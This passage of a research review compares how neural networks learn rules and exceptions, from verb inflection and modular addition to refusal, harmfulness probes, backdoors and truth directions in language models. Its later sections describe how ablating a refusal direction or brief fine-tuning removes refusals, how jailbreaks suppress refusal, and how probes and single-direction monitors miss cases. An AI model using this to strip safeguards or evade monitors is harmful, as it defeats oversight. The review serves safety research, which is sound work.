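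On real verbs they hadn't seen in training, the three best designs inflected 55 to 58% of irregular forms and 67 to 72% of regular ones correctly when 10% of the training verbs followed the irregular pattern. When 90% did, all five designs inflected 88 to 90% of irregular forms correctly but only 24 to 29% of regular ones. The models therefore did worse on whichever group was rare, even when that group was regular.

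The best model designs extended only part of the pattern to invented verbs. In the 10% condition, they used the expected stem in 79 to 88% of subjunctive forms but in no more than 4% of forms like *pongo*. People used it more often in forms like *pongo* (37%) than in the subjunctive (27 to 29%). Some of the models' difficulty may come from consonant changes in the invented verbs that don't occur in Spanish.

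In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, Zhang (2026) trained two transformers to form the past tense of 3,958 Japanese verbs. Most verbs ending in *-eru* behave like *taberu* ("to eat"), which becomes *tabeta*. But 37 verbs need a double consonant, such as *akirekaeru*, which becomes *akirekaetta*. These verbs made up 0.9% of the data but accounted for 30% of one model's errors and 43% of the other's, across five training runs each. The usual mistake was to leave out the extra consonant, as if the verb were regular.

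Removing these 37 verbs raised one model's accuracy from 97.7% to 99.8%, while removing all 157 irregular verbs raised it only to 98.9%. In the other model, the two changes had almost the same effect. Zhang trained each model only once per condition, and the gap between 99.8% and 98.9% is about three verbs. The removed verbs were also missing from the test data, which made the test easier. The evidence that errors are concentrated is therefore stronger than the evidence that these verbs disrupt learning of the others.

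Such studies are hard to compare because their training data and tests differ. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models* that inconsistent training and evaluation have caused much of the confusion over whether neural networks learn word forms as people do.

### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

The linguist Charles Yang has proposed an exact limit, called the Tolerance Principle. Belth, Payne and colleagues (2021), in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, a paper that Yang co-wrote, state it as follows. A learner will extend a rule that covers *N* different items to new ones only if the number of exceptions, *e*, satisfies

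*e* ≤ *N*/ln *N*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 16 items, the limit is 16/2.77, or 5.77, so a rule can survive five exceptions but not six. For 1,000 items, it is about 145. The limit falls from 36% of the items to about 14%, which means that a learner with a small vocabulary can tolerate a larger share of exceptions.

The formula comes from comparing how long two kinds of memory search would take. Suppose a speaker checks a list of words from most to least frequent, and the word in position *r* occurs in proportion to 1/*r*, as is roughly true of real vocabularies. If all *N* words are on the list, the average search takes about *N*/ln *N* steps. If the speaker has a rule, the list contains only the *e* exceptions, but the speaker must check all of them, which takes *e* steps, before applying the rule to any other word. The rule therefore saves time roughly when *e* is less than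 *N*/ln *N*.

Belth and colleagues used a collection of speech to children with 1,494 English past-tense verbs, of which 120 were irregular. The Tolerance Principle allows up to 204 exceptions for that many verbs, so *-ed* qualifies as a rule. The principle also separates the regular and variable endings in the GPT-J experiment. For *-able*, the 1,034 nouns in *-ness* fall below the limit of about 1,290 exceptions. The exceptions exceed the limit for both *-ive* (2,438 exceptions to *-ity*, with a limit of about 785) and *-ous* (1,372 exceptions to *-ness*, with a limit of about 463). The principle therefore predicts a sharp divide between these endings, whereas GPT-J's behaviour varied gradually.

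A rule that fails for a whole vocabulary may work for part of it. None of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns to be a general rule, but a learner can divide nouns by gender and final sound and look for a narrower rule in each group. Belth and colleagues wrote a program that does this.

The principle fits some evidence from children. They wrongly regularise about 8 to 10% of past tenses, but one large study found that they wrongly extend an irregular pattern only 0.2% of the time. In Berko's 1958 experiment, only one of 86 children gave *glang* as the past tense of *gling*, although *glang* was common among the adults.

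*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) reviews a more direct test, in experiments with 14-month-old infants. The infants heard 16 sentences, most of which changed the order of words in the same way. They learned the pattern when five of the sentences were exceptions, but not when six were. They did about as well with five exceptions as with none. In an earlier experiment, learning depended on the number of different sentences, not on how often they were repeated.

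The evidence from older learners is less consistent. In one experiment with an artificial language, children aged five to seven behaved as the principle predicts, while adults matched the frequencies they had heard. In another, both the number of different items and their repetition affected adults.

### The BabyBERTa test

Friedman and colleagues ran a similar test on BabyBERTa, a small transformer designed to learn from about as much language as a child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of random words. In sentences that followed the rule, three words appeared and then reappeared with the first two swapped (*A B C B A C*). In the exceptions, the last two were swapped (*A B C A C B*). The researchers then used new words to test whether the model assigned a higher probability to the rule's order than to an order that had never appeared in training (*A B C C A B*).

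The model needed thousands of sentences to learn what infants learn from fewer than 20. Its accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, and often stayed high even when that share was well above the predicted limit. None of six statistical tests showed a significant jump at the limit.

Repeating the data also helped. The model learned nothing from four passes through 4,000 sentences but a substantial amount from ten, which worked about as well as four passes through 10,000 sentences.

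A model could pass this test by ruling out an order it had never seen, without learning which of the two familiar orders was more common. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the researchers trained models on strings of 16 zeros and ones, most of which began with 1. They then tested whether the models preferred a new string beginning with 1 to the same string beginning with 0. Learning was again gradual, with no significant drop at the limit.

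Repetition and variety probably both matter, but these experiments don't establish how much each contributes. Each extra pass through the data also gives the model more training, and a network that starts with random weights needs a lot of it, so the effect of repetition doesn't show that variety is unimportant. In Ma and Gao's study, reducing the number of different regular verbs made transformers worse at inflecting new ones.

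### Safety norms with exceptions

None of these studies trained a model on a safety norm, so what follows is inference. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 different requests for help breaking into computer systems. The model should refuse all but 150, where it should help because the user has permission to test the system. According to the Tolerance Principle, the model could learn a general rule with 140 exceptions but not with 150.

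The results from BabyBERTa and GPT-J suggest that language models have no such threshold. Each additional exception might make refusals slightly less reliable, especially for requests that resemble the exceptions. If one exception appeared hundreds of times in the training data, the model might comply with a dangerous request that looked like it, just as *manipulativeness* may have led GPT-J to choose *-ness* for *pepulative*. Removing duplicates might reduce this risk.

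The exceptions in this example also share a reason, the user's permission. A model might learn that reason as a narrower rule, much as a learner can find separate rules for groups of German nouns. That should be easier than learning 150 unrelated exceptions if the training examples make the reason clear. But it could fail if the model learned a superficial sign of permission instead, such as the phrase "security test".

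BabyBERTa started with random weights, while a developer would normally start with a model already trained on a lot of text about hacking and permission. That model might need far fewer examples, so the numbers from BabyBERTa don't carry over. The developer could measure the effect directly by training several copies of the model, varying the number of exceptions and how often they are repeated. The test requests should be new and range from very similar to the exceptions to very different from them. The developer should also report results separately for each kind of exception. In the Japanese study, overall accuracy was about 97%, but the models got one group of verbs wrong about half the time.

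## How to separate general from item-specific machinery in the weights

To separate a general rule from memorised examples in a network, researchers can remove some of the weights and check whether the network loses its general ability, its memory for particular items, or both. The clearest experiments use small networks, because the experimenters know the rule and can choose the exceptions.

### Addition with wrong answers

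In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, then 100 + 20 = 7. Experimenters create exceptions by replacing some answers in the training data with random wrong ones. A network can produce the correct answers by rule, but it has to memorise each wrong one separately.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a two-layer network on half of all possible sums and gave 35% of them wrong answers. The network memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly every new sum right. Earlier work had shown that networks solve this task with weights that rise and fall in regular waves, so the researchers measured how far a single frequency dominated each neuron's weights. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the strengths of the different frequencies, the score is

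(*x*₁⁴ + *x*₂⁴ + …) / (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …)²

This score equals 1 if one frequency has all the strength, and 1/*n* if *n* frequencies share it equally. The neurons formed a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When the researchers deleted the low-scoring neurons first, the network lost the wrong answers but still added correctly. When they deleted the high-scoring neurons first, it kept the wrong answers and lost the ability to add.

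Penalising large weights during training also prevented the memorisation. The network then gave the correct sum even for examples with wrong answers in the training data, much as a child says *goed* despite hearing *went*.

These results suggest two mechanisms in separate neurons. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a less clear separation when they trained a network on addition with as many as 80% of the answers wrong. They could recover the addition rule from the weights, even though the network's output suggested it had failed to learn it.

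The network could still learn the rule when four in five examples contradicted it, because the wrong answers were random. Each of the 112 possible wrong answers to a sum had a probability of only about 0.7%, while the correct answer had a probability of 20%, so the rule was the only consistent pattern in the data. If the wrong answers had followed a pattern of their own, as quasi-regular verbs do, the network might have learned that pattern instead.

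### Filtering out the exceptions

The recovery method depends on how waves can add numbers. Consider a neuron with frequency ω, and let θ = 2πω/113. Its weights for the two inputs, *a* and *b*, and for a possible answer, *c*, are

*u*(*a*) = cos(θ*a* + φ₁)

*v*(*b*) = cos(θ*b* + φ₂)

*w*(*c*) = cos(θ*c* + φ₁ + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. Suppose the neuron squares the sum of its inputs, as in the network of Doshi and colleagues. It then adds *w*(*c*)[*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)]² to the score for answer *c*. Expanding this gives ½ cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), plus other terms that depend on φ₁ and φ₂ and cancel across many neurons with different shifts. Adding cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over all 56 possible frequencies gives 56 if *c* is the correct answer and −0.5 if it is any other number. The correct answer therefore gets by far the highest score.

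Liu and Lu's main networks replaced negative numbers with zero instead of squaring, and nobody has an exact formula for such networks. They guessed that the rule would still be in each neuron's strongest frequency and filtered the trained network as follows:

1. Take one neuron's output weights, a list of 113 numbers with one for each possible answer.
2. Use a Fourier transform to express the list as a sum of waves, and find the strongest frequency.
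3. Keep only that frequency in the output weights.
4. Keep only the same frequency in the neuron's two lists of input weights.
5. Repeat this for every neuron and combine the results into a new network.
6. Combine everything that the filter removed into a second network, and test the two separately.

Even after training on data in which 80% of the answers were wrong, the first network reached near-perfect accuracy on new sums. The second reproduced many of the memorised wrong answers but contributed little to correct addition.

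Liu and Lu then tried to separate the rule from the exceptions by sorting whole neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had done. They ranked the neurons by the earlier frequency score, or by the largest contribution each could make to the output, and kept the group that did best on a separate set of sums. Selecting neurons helped, especially when few answers were wrong, but much less than filtering the full network. Filtering only the selected neurons also did worse than filtering all of them, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule. In these networks, many neurons help both to do the addition and to store the exceptions.

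The two studies used different activation functions and training objectives, as well as different shares of wrong answers, so Doshi and colleagues may have been right about their own network. Whether a rule and its exceptions occupy separate neurons seems to depend on the network and how it was trained.

A rougher version of the filter worked on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output matrix reduced its accuracy on the memorised wrong answers from 100% to 36.8% and raised its accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%.

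The main limitation is that experimenters must already know what form the rule takes. They could search for waves because mathematicians had already worked out how waves solve modular addition. Nobody has a comparable formula for honesty or refusal. The filter also doesn't split the network into two parts that add up to the original, because each neuron applies a non-linear function to its combined input.

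The most important result for safety tests is that a network can have a general ability that doesn't show in its output. A model that behaves inconsistently on new cases may still represent the relevant concept in a general way, and a probe may be able to detect that representation.

### Wrong answers that depend on the rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers, to see what happens inside it when it gives a memorised answer. They decoded its residual stream after each layer, using the matrix that normally produces the final output, and checked the first digit of the answer.

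For sums with memorised wrong answers, the digit decoded from a late layer was correct about half the time and matched the memorised answer only about 10% of the time. One layer later, it matched the memorised answer almost every time. The network had apparently computed the correct answer and then replaced it.

Memorising a wrong answer could change a single neuron only slightly. The network had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, although the correct sum is 7564. Before that, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards its general pattern was much the same, but its response to this addition had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activations, the network became much worse at reproducing the memorised wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly.

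This resembles McClelland and Patterson's account of *kept* as a regular past tense with a local correction. It fits less well with the idea that a stored form blocks the rule, because here the network still does much of the regular computation.

A second task showed that memorised answers can depend on that computation. The network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require it to identify Adam's mentor first. It could give a memorised wrong answer without this step, by linking the question directly to the answer. Yet when Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the residual stream, the network became worse at giving both correct and memorised answers, though the effect on memorised answers was smaller.

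They also disabled the attention heads that mattered most. This usually damaged the memorised answers less than the correct ones, so they concluded that the network doesn't look up each exception with a single key. It seems to combine evidence from several parts of the input, and can often still retrieve the answer when one part is missing.

The studies disagree about whether networks learn the rule or the exceptions first. In the four-digit task, the network at first gave correct answers to the examples with wrong labels, and memorised those labels only later. Liu and Lu found that accuracy rose slightly sooner on the wrong labels. They attribute this to updating the weights on all the training data at once instead of on small batches. They also saw the effect with handwritten digits, but there early accuracy on the wrong labels was only about 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

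All these networks were small, and size affects how many exceptions a network can keep. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that small networks briefly learned a rare task each time they saw it, then lost it as they trained on common tasks. Larger networks retained it and improved the next time they saw it. Among language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex. A current language model may therefore hold rare exceptions that a small test network would forget.

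### Curvature of the loss

The loss measures how badly a model predicts its data. If training has brought the weights close to a minimum of the loss, moving them a small distance δ in some direction raises the loss by about ½*c*δ², where *c* is the curvature in that direction. A direction is sharp if *c* is large and flat if *c* is close to zero. Moving the weights a small distance in a flat direction makes little difference to the model's predictions.

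Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharply curved, since a small change in the weights can make the model forget it. But Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that when the loss is averaged over many examples, the weight directions used to memorise individual examples are flatter than the shared ones. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 examples, and all of them depend on a shared direction with a curvature of 1. Each example also has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the others. Averaged over all the examples, the shared direction has a curvature of 1, while each individual direction has a curvature of 100/1,000, or 0.1.

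This suggests a way to remove memorised items without listing them. The researchers applied it to MLP matrices in OLMo-2 7B:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each position, save the vector *a* that enters the matrix and the gradient *g* at its output. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each output number.
2. Average *aa*ᵀ over all positions to get a matrix *A*, and average *gg*ᵀ to get a matrix *G*. These are the covariances, without subtraction of the mean.
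3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. These are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures the average squared size of the inputs or gradients along it. Call the eigenvectors of *A* *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Call those of *G* *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on.
4. Rewrite the weight matrix *W* as a sum of components *C*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ. Each component reads its input along *v*ⱼ and writes its output along *u*ᵢ.
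5. Estimate the curvature of each component as λᵢμⱼ, and order the components from sharp to flat.
6. Keep the sharpest components until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the others to zero.

The product λᵢμⱼ comes from an approximation called K-FAC. The exact curvature would require a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large for a model this size.

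Before removing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text used the flat directions more than other text did. They measured how strongly the vectors entering the layer 22 MLP extended along its input directions. Along the flattest half of these directions, activation was 23.1% higher for memorised passages than for ordinary text. Along the sharpest tenth, it was 26% higher for ordinary text. These differences match the prediction, but both kinds of text used both sets of directions.

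### Abilities that fell and held

Merullo and colleagues then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. Its success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and on famous historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%.

The comparison with another method suggests that the edit removed something general about recitation. The other method uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove. It reduced recitation to 6.0% on passages similar to those in the list, but only to 60.0% on the quotations, which were not in the list.

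Other abilities varied widely in how well they survived:

| Task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

For facts, this order fits the staged account of recall, in which the MLPs look up an attribute and attention selects it. A question about a supplied text doesn't require the lookup. Accuracy also fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original on the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

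Averaging can explain this difference, because a frequent fact contributes to the average more often and so looks less flat. The method may therefore miss common exceptions. If word forms behave like facts, removing the flat components would damage the rare *wrung* before the common *went*. The relation between companies and their chief executives was also the one that linear maps in GPT-J had failed to reproduce. But the researchers ordered the relations by how linear they had been in another model, which is only a rough substitute for counting how often each fact occurs.

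The drop in arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model had to add 20, 80 and 160 sheep. It wrote the same reasoning as before, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many small calculations, or it may use a general method whose weights do little else. Those weights would be flat on average even though they implement a rule. Flatness shows that few examples in the sample depended on a component, which isn't enough to identify it as a memorised exception.

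The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler method that ignores the training data and removes the weakest components of the matrices did about as well, with recitation at 3.0% on passages and 17.5% on quotations. Ordering components by curvature may therefore matter less to the result than it seems. Although the curvature calculation needs no list of memorised passages, the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

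An experiment with images is closer to the addition studies. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures, 10% of which had random labels. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6% of those randomly labelled pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, these figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Memorised answers had been masking a more general ability, which the researchers could uncover without knowing the form of the rule.

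### Two routes for copying text

Psychologists also debate whether reading uses two mechanisms. Many think readers can pronounce a word either by converting its letters into sounds or by recognising the whole word. Some people with brain damage seem to have lost only the ability to convert letters into sounds. One patient read *canary* as "parrot" and *college* as "school", so he understood the words but could not sound them out.

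In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in language models between concept induction heads, which copy a whole word even if it has several tokens, and token induction heads. These two sets of attention heads supplied the earlier meaning and written-form filters, respectively.

To find them, the researchers used prompts that repeat a sequence, so that the model can predict what comes next by copying. A word such as *waxwing* might consist of the tokens *w*, *ax* and *wing*. They recorded each head's output just before the repeated word began and inserted it into a prompt without the first copy. If this raised the probability of the second token, *ax*, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

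They then disabled each set of heads by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the token heads stopped the model from copying random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Disabling the concept heads harmed those three tasks but didn't affect the copying of random tokens. The model could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either set of heads is enough for that. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effects of disabling token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

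Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. For instance, it changed "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b rewrote a loop in a program as a shorter expression with the same purpose.

The tasks might have differed in some other way, as might also have been true for the brain-damaged patients who seemed to show separate systems for regular and irregular verbs. For example, translation might have declined more because it involved longer words. Feucht and colleagues checked this with single-token words and found the same pattern, though weaker. The division is also imperfect because some heads contribute to both routes.

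This is good evidence that a language model can have two partly separate routes to the same output, though the routes don't correspond to a rule and a list of exceptions. Token heads can copy a sequence the model has never seen, much as the *-ed* rule applies to any verb, and concept heads also apply one procedure to many words. Both copy information from the prompt, whereas *went* has to come from the weights. The finding therefore makes a dual-route account of word forms or refusals more plausible, but doesn't test one.

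### Curvature, backdoors and refusal

Nobody appears to have published a test of this curvature edit on refusal, misalignment or backdoors (behaviours set off by a hidden trigger). The results on memorisation suggest that behaviour dependent on a rare trigger should rely on weight components that are flat on average, so removing them might weaken it while leaving ordinary refusals intact. However, the edit could also remove refusals that the model learned from only a few examples.

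In June 2026, Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues combined curvature estimates from K-FAC with interventions on activations to find the parts of a small Llama model that carried a backdoor. They then repaired only those parts. A backdoor may be hard to isolate completely, though. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that the few weight directions a backdoor had taken over could not produce the backdoor behaviour without the ordinary directions around them.

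Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, used curvature to repair refusals after further training had weakened them. Their update is based on

*H*⁻¹*g*

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *H* is the curvature of the loss on examples where the model should keep its abilities. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* makes the largest changes in directions that are flat for those examples. In Llama-3.1 8B, the share of harmful responses fell to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best alternative they tested. If a repair of this kind lies mainly in flat directions, an edit that later removes flat directions might undo it.

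Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the curvature of refusal directly. For each block of weights, they calculated how much of the curvature lay in the single sharpest direction. Across the model, the share was 49% for refusals and 27% for science questions. They took these measurements on the baseline model, before its safety training, using the gradients of refusal texts, so the higher share does not establish that the model refuses by a rule that many requests share. Refusals tend to be worded more alike than answers to science questions, and that alone could explain part of the concentration.

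The researchers also found that training a safe model on just 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests it answered from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. When they decoded the residual stream layer by layer, they saw that words associated with refusal still became more probable in the middle and late layers, but words associated with compliance became even more probable, so the model complied. As in the addition experiments, the network still contained a signal that the output did not show, and a monitor that reads the middle layers might detect it.

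## Refusal, truthfulness and broad misalignment under these tests

Refusal and truthfulness are good candidates for safety-relevant concepts that work like *-ed*. Chat models refuse requests on all sorts of topics in much the same words, and almost any statement can be true or false. Broad misalignment is a third candidate, because a model trained to misbehave on one narrow topic sometimes starts to misbehave on many others. The table gives the best-supported answers to the four questions for each concept. Harmfulness has its own row because a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

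| Concept | Does it extend to new cases? | Can a linear probe read it? | Do items share weights? | What sets it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Mostly, though some rewordings get past it | Yes, but different kinds of refusal have different directions | Probably in part | Broad conditions |
| Harmfulness of a request | Yes, when someone asks the model directly | Yes, but a probe trained on one collection of requests can fail on others | Little evidence | Broad conditions |
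| Truth of a plain statement | Yes | Yes, if the training data include negated statements | Little evidence | Broad conditions |
| Broad misalignment | Partly, and less on prompts unlike the training data | Often, but the direction depends on the training data | Yes, in the simplest demonstrations | Broad or narrow conditions, depending on the training data |

The answers about weights are the least certain because most of these studies changed a model's activations. Changing activations can show that an internal state matters, but not how the model stores what produces that state.

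### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues gave the simplest account of refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each chat model, they averaged the internal vectors for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference, *r*. With *r̂* as *r* scaled to a length of 1, they replaced every vector *h* in the model with

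*h* − (*h*·*r̂*)*r̂*

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *r*. Models that had refused nearly all the harmful requests now answered many of them. Adding *r* instead made the models refuse harmless requests. One operation that works whatever the request is about looks a lot like the rule for *-ed*.

Later studies found more than one such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to cause refusals, removing it had to stop the model refusing harmful requests, and removing it had to leave answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole families of directions of the form

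*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + …

where the vectors *b* are perpendicular to one another and none of the weights λ is negative. They call such a family a concept cone, and every direction inside it controls refusal. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one may change how later layers use another. But the researchers also found directions that stayed independent when they tested for this. A monitor that follows only one direction could therefore miss a refusal that the model produces through another.

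*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. It compared 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and questions that treat the model as a human being. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

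Those figures are weak evidence that the directions have anything in common. Most of the directions are computed by subtracting the same average for benign prompts, and that alone can make them look similar. If *a*, *b* and *c* are mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between *a* − *c* and *b* − *c* is 0.5, even though the cosine between *a* and *b* is 0.

In all three models that Joad and colleagues tested, adding any of the 11 refusal directions had nearly the same effect and made the model refuse both harmful and benign requests more often. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Removing the direction for safety refusals almost stopped refusals of that kind, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or ambiguous, that asked for something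 it couldn't do, or that treated it as human. Removing a direction built from all 11 sets suppressed every kind of refusal.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features specific to a topic or style. Like *kept*, each kind of refusal seems to combine a shared pattern with a local correction. A refusal probe trained only on dangerous requests would probably detect the core, but it might score other kinds of refusal below the alarm threshold. Adding some examples of each kind to the training data would fix this.

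### Harmfulness without refusal

A monitor for misuse has to recognise harmful requests, including those the model doesn't refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.

They then examined the model's mistakes, where harmfulness and refusal don't coincide. At the end of the instruction, the vectors for harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to those for other harmful requests, and the vectors for harmless requests that it refused lay closer to those for other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, the vectors in both groups lay closer to those for requests that had received the same response, whether acceptance or refusal.

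To test whether the two directions have different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer *Certainly* for yes and *No* for no. Moving the vectors along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from *No* to *Certainly*. Moving them along the refusal direction generally left it at *No*, even though the same change makes the model refuse an ordinary request. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect what the model does more than how it classifies the request.

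Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, seem to work by suppressing refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector that used this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content. Retraining models to accept harmful requests also changed the signal little.

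The two concepts may also arise at different stages of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed them through the training of OLMo-3-7B. A set of directions for moral content formed during pretraining on general text. After the later training that turns the model into a chat assistant, these directions still had a cosine of about 0.76 with their earlier form. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model, so later training must have built most of it. This may help explain why training on 100 harmless examples could undo most of a model's refusals in the study by Guo and colleagues.

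Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the internal vectors between 42 pairs of matched requests. Copying more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals levelled off at the level reached by copying a single harm direction alone. When the refusal direction was removed, refusals fell from 25% to zero and the moral judgement score barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73.

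However, this causal evidence comes from one model, which refused only a quarter of the test requests to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to base refusals on broader moral content. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers, and this reasoning could turn a refusal into an acceptance or the reverse. A probe applied before such a model starts reasoning may therefore predict the wrong decision.

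### Probes for malicious requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious requests can fail almost completely on new ones, although the evidence for a harmfulness direction suggests they should work well. They trained each probe on internal vectors from a Gemma, Llama or Qwen model, using one collection of malicious requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on unseen requests from the same collections.

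The best classifier recognised 43% of malicious requests from two other collections, and the worst recognised none. The classifier for Llama-3.1-70B trained on a collection called ForbiddenQuestions fell from 99.4% to 0.5% and 0.4% on the other two. Classifiers did no better with larger models, or with early or middle layers.

Three further tests suggest what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without using the language model at all, usually scored above 95% on the original collections.
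- The researchers replaced the harmful content of requests while keeping the wording around it, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe for Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the altered requests from one collection. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, it flagged only 4%.
- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40 to 80% of the time.

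A past-tense probe that had learned to recognise *-ed* would make similar mistakes. These mistakes don't show that the models lack a general representation of harmfulness. Three of the models classified 96.5 to 100% of requests correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether the requests were safe.

With only one malicious and one ordinary collection, a classifier could also separate them by any consistent difference, such as questions versus commands, without detecting malice. Accuracy depends on the threshold too, so a score near zero could partly reflect a threshold that doesn't suit the new data.

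David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, got much better results with more varied training data in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They used 13 collections of malicious and ordinary prompts, and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. In one version of this test, the AUROC was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.74 for Gemma-4-12B.

David and Fomin then added an instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the model's vector at the end of this instruction. In Gemma, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.93. They attribute the rise to the instruction aligning the vectors for malicious requests from different sources, which had pointed in different directions. The average gain in their main test was smaller, at most about four percentage points.

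The labels *A* and *B*, which are unrelated to harm, raised the AUROC about as much as *malicious* and *benign*. An instruction to read the message carefully did not help in Llama and had a small effect in the other two models. Asking for a classification seems to matter more than naming the categories, although naming them did help when the probe's false alarms were limited to 1%.

The difference between the two studies resembles the effect of type frequency on verbs, since a probe trained on many different collections is more likely to find what they share. But the studies used different models and measures, so variety may not explain the whole difference. David and Fomin also don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself, since the malicious prompts in all 13 collections could share some other feature.

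### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Their evidence included probes and experiments that changed the models' activations. They found that a simple method based on averages, like the one used for refusal, identified truth directions better than other linear probes did.

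Negation makes such a direction harder to find. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth probes trained on ordinary statements could fail when the statements contained *not*. Bürger and colleagues later explained this with two directions instead of one. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the vector, their account is

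*h* = τ*g* + τ*p* *q*

where *g* is a general truth direction. The second direction, *q*, marks whether the statement would be true without the word *not*. "Paris is not in Italy" is true, so it has a positive component along *g*, but "Paris is in Italy" is false, so the component along *q* is negative.

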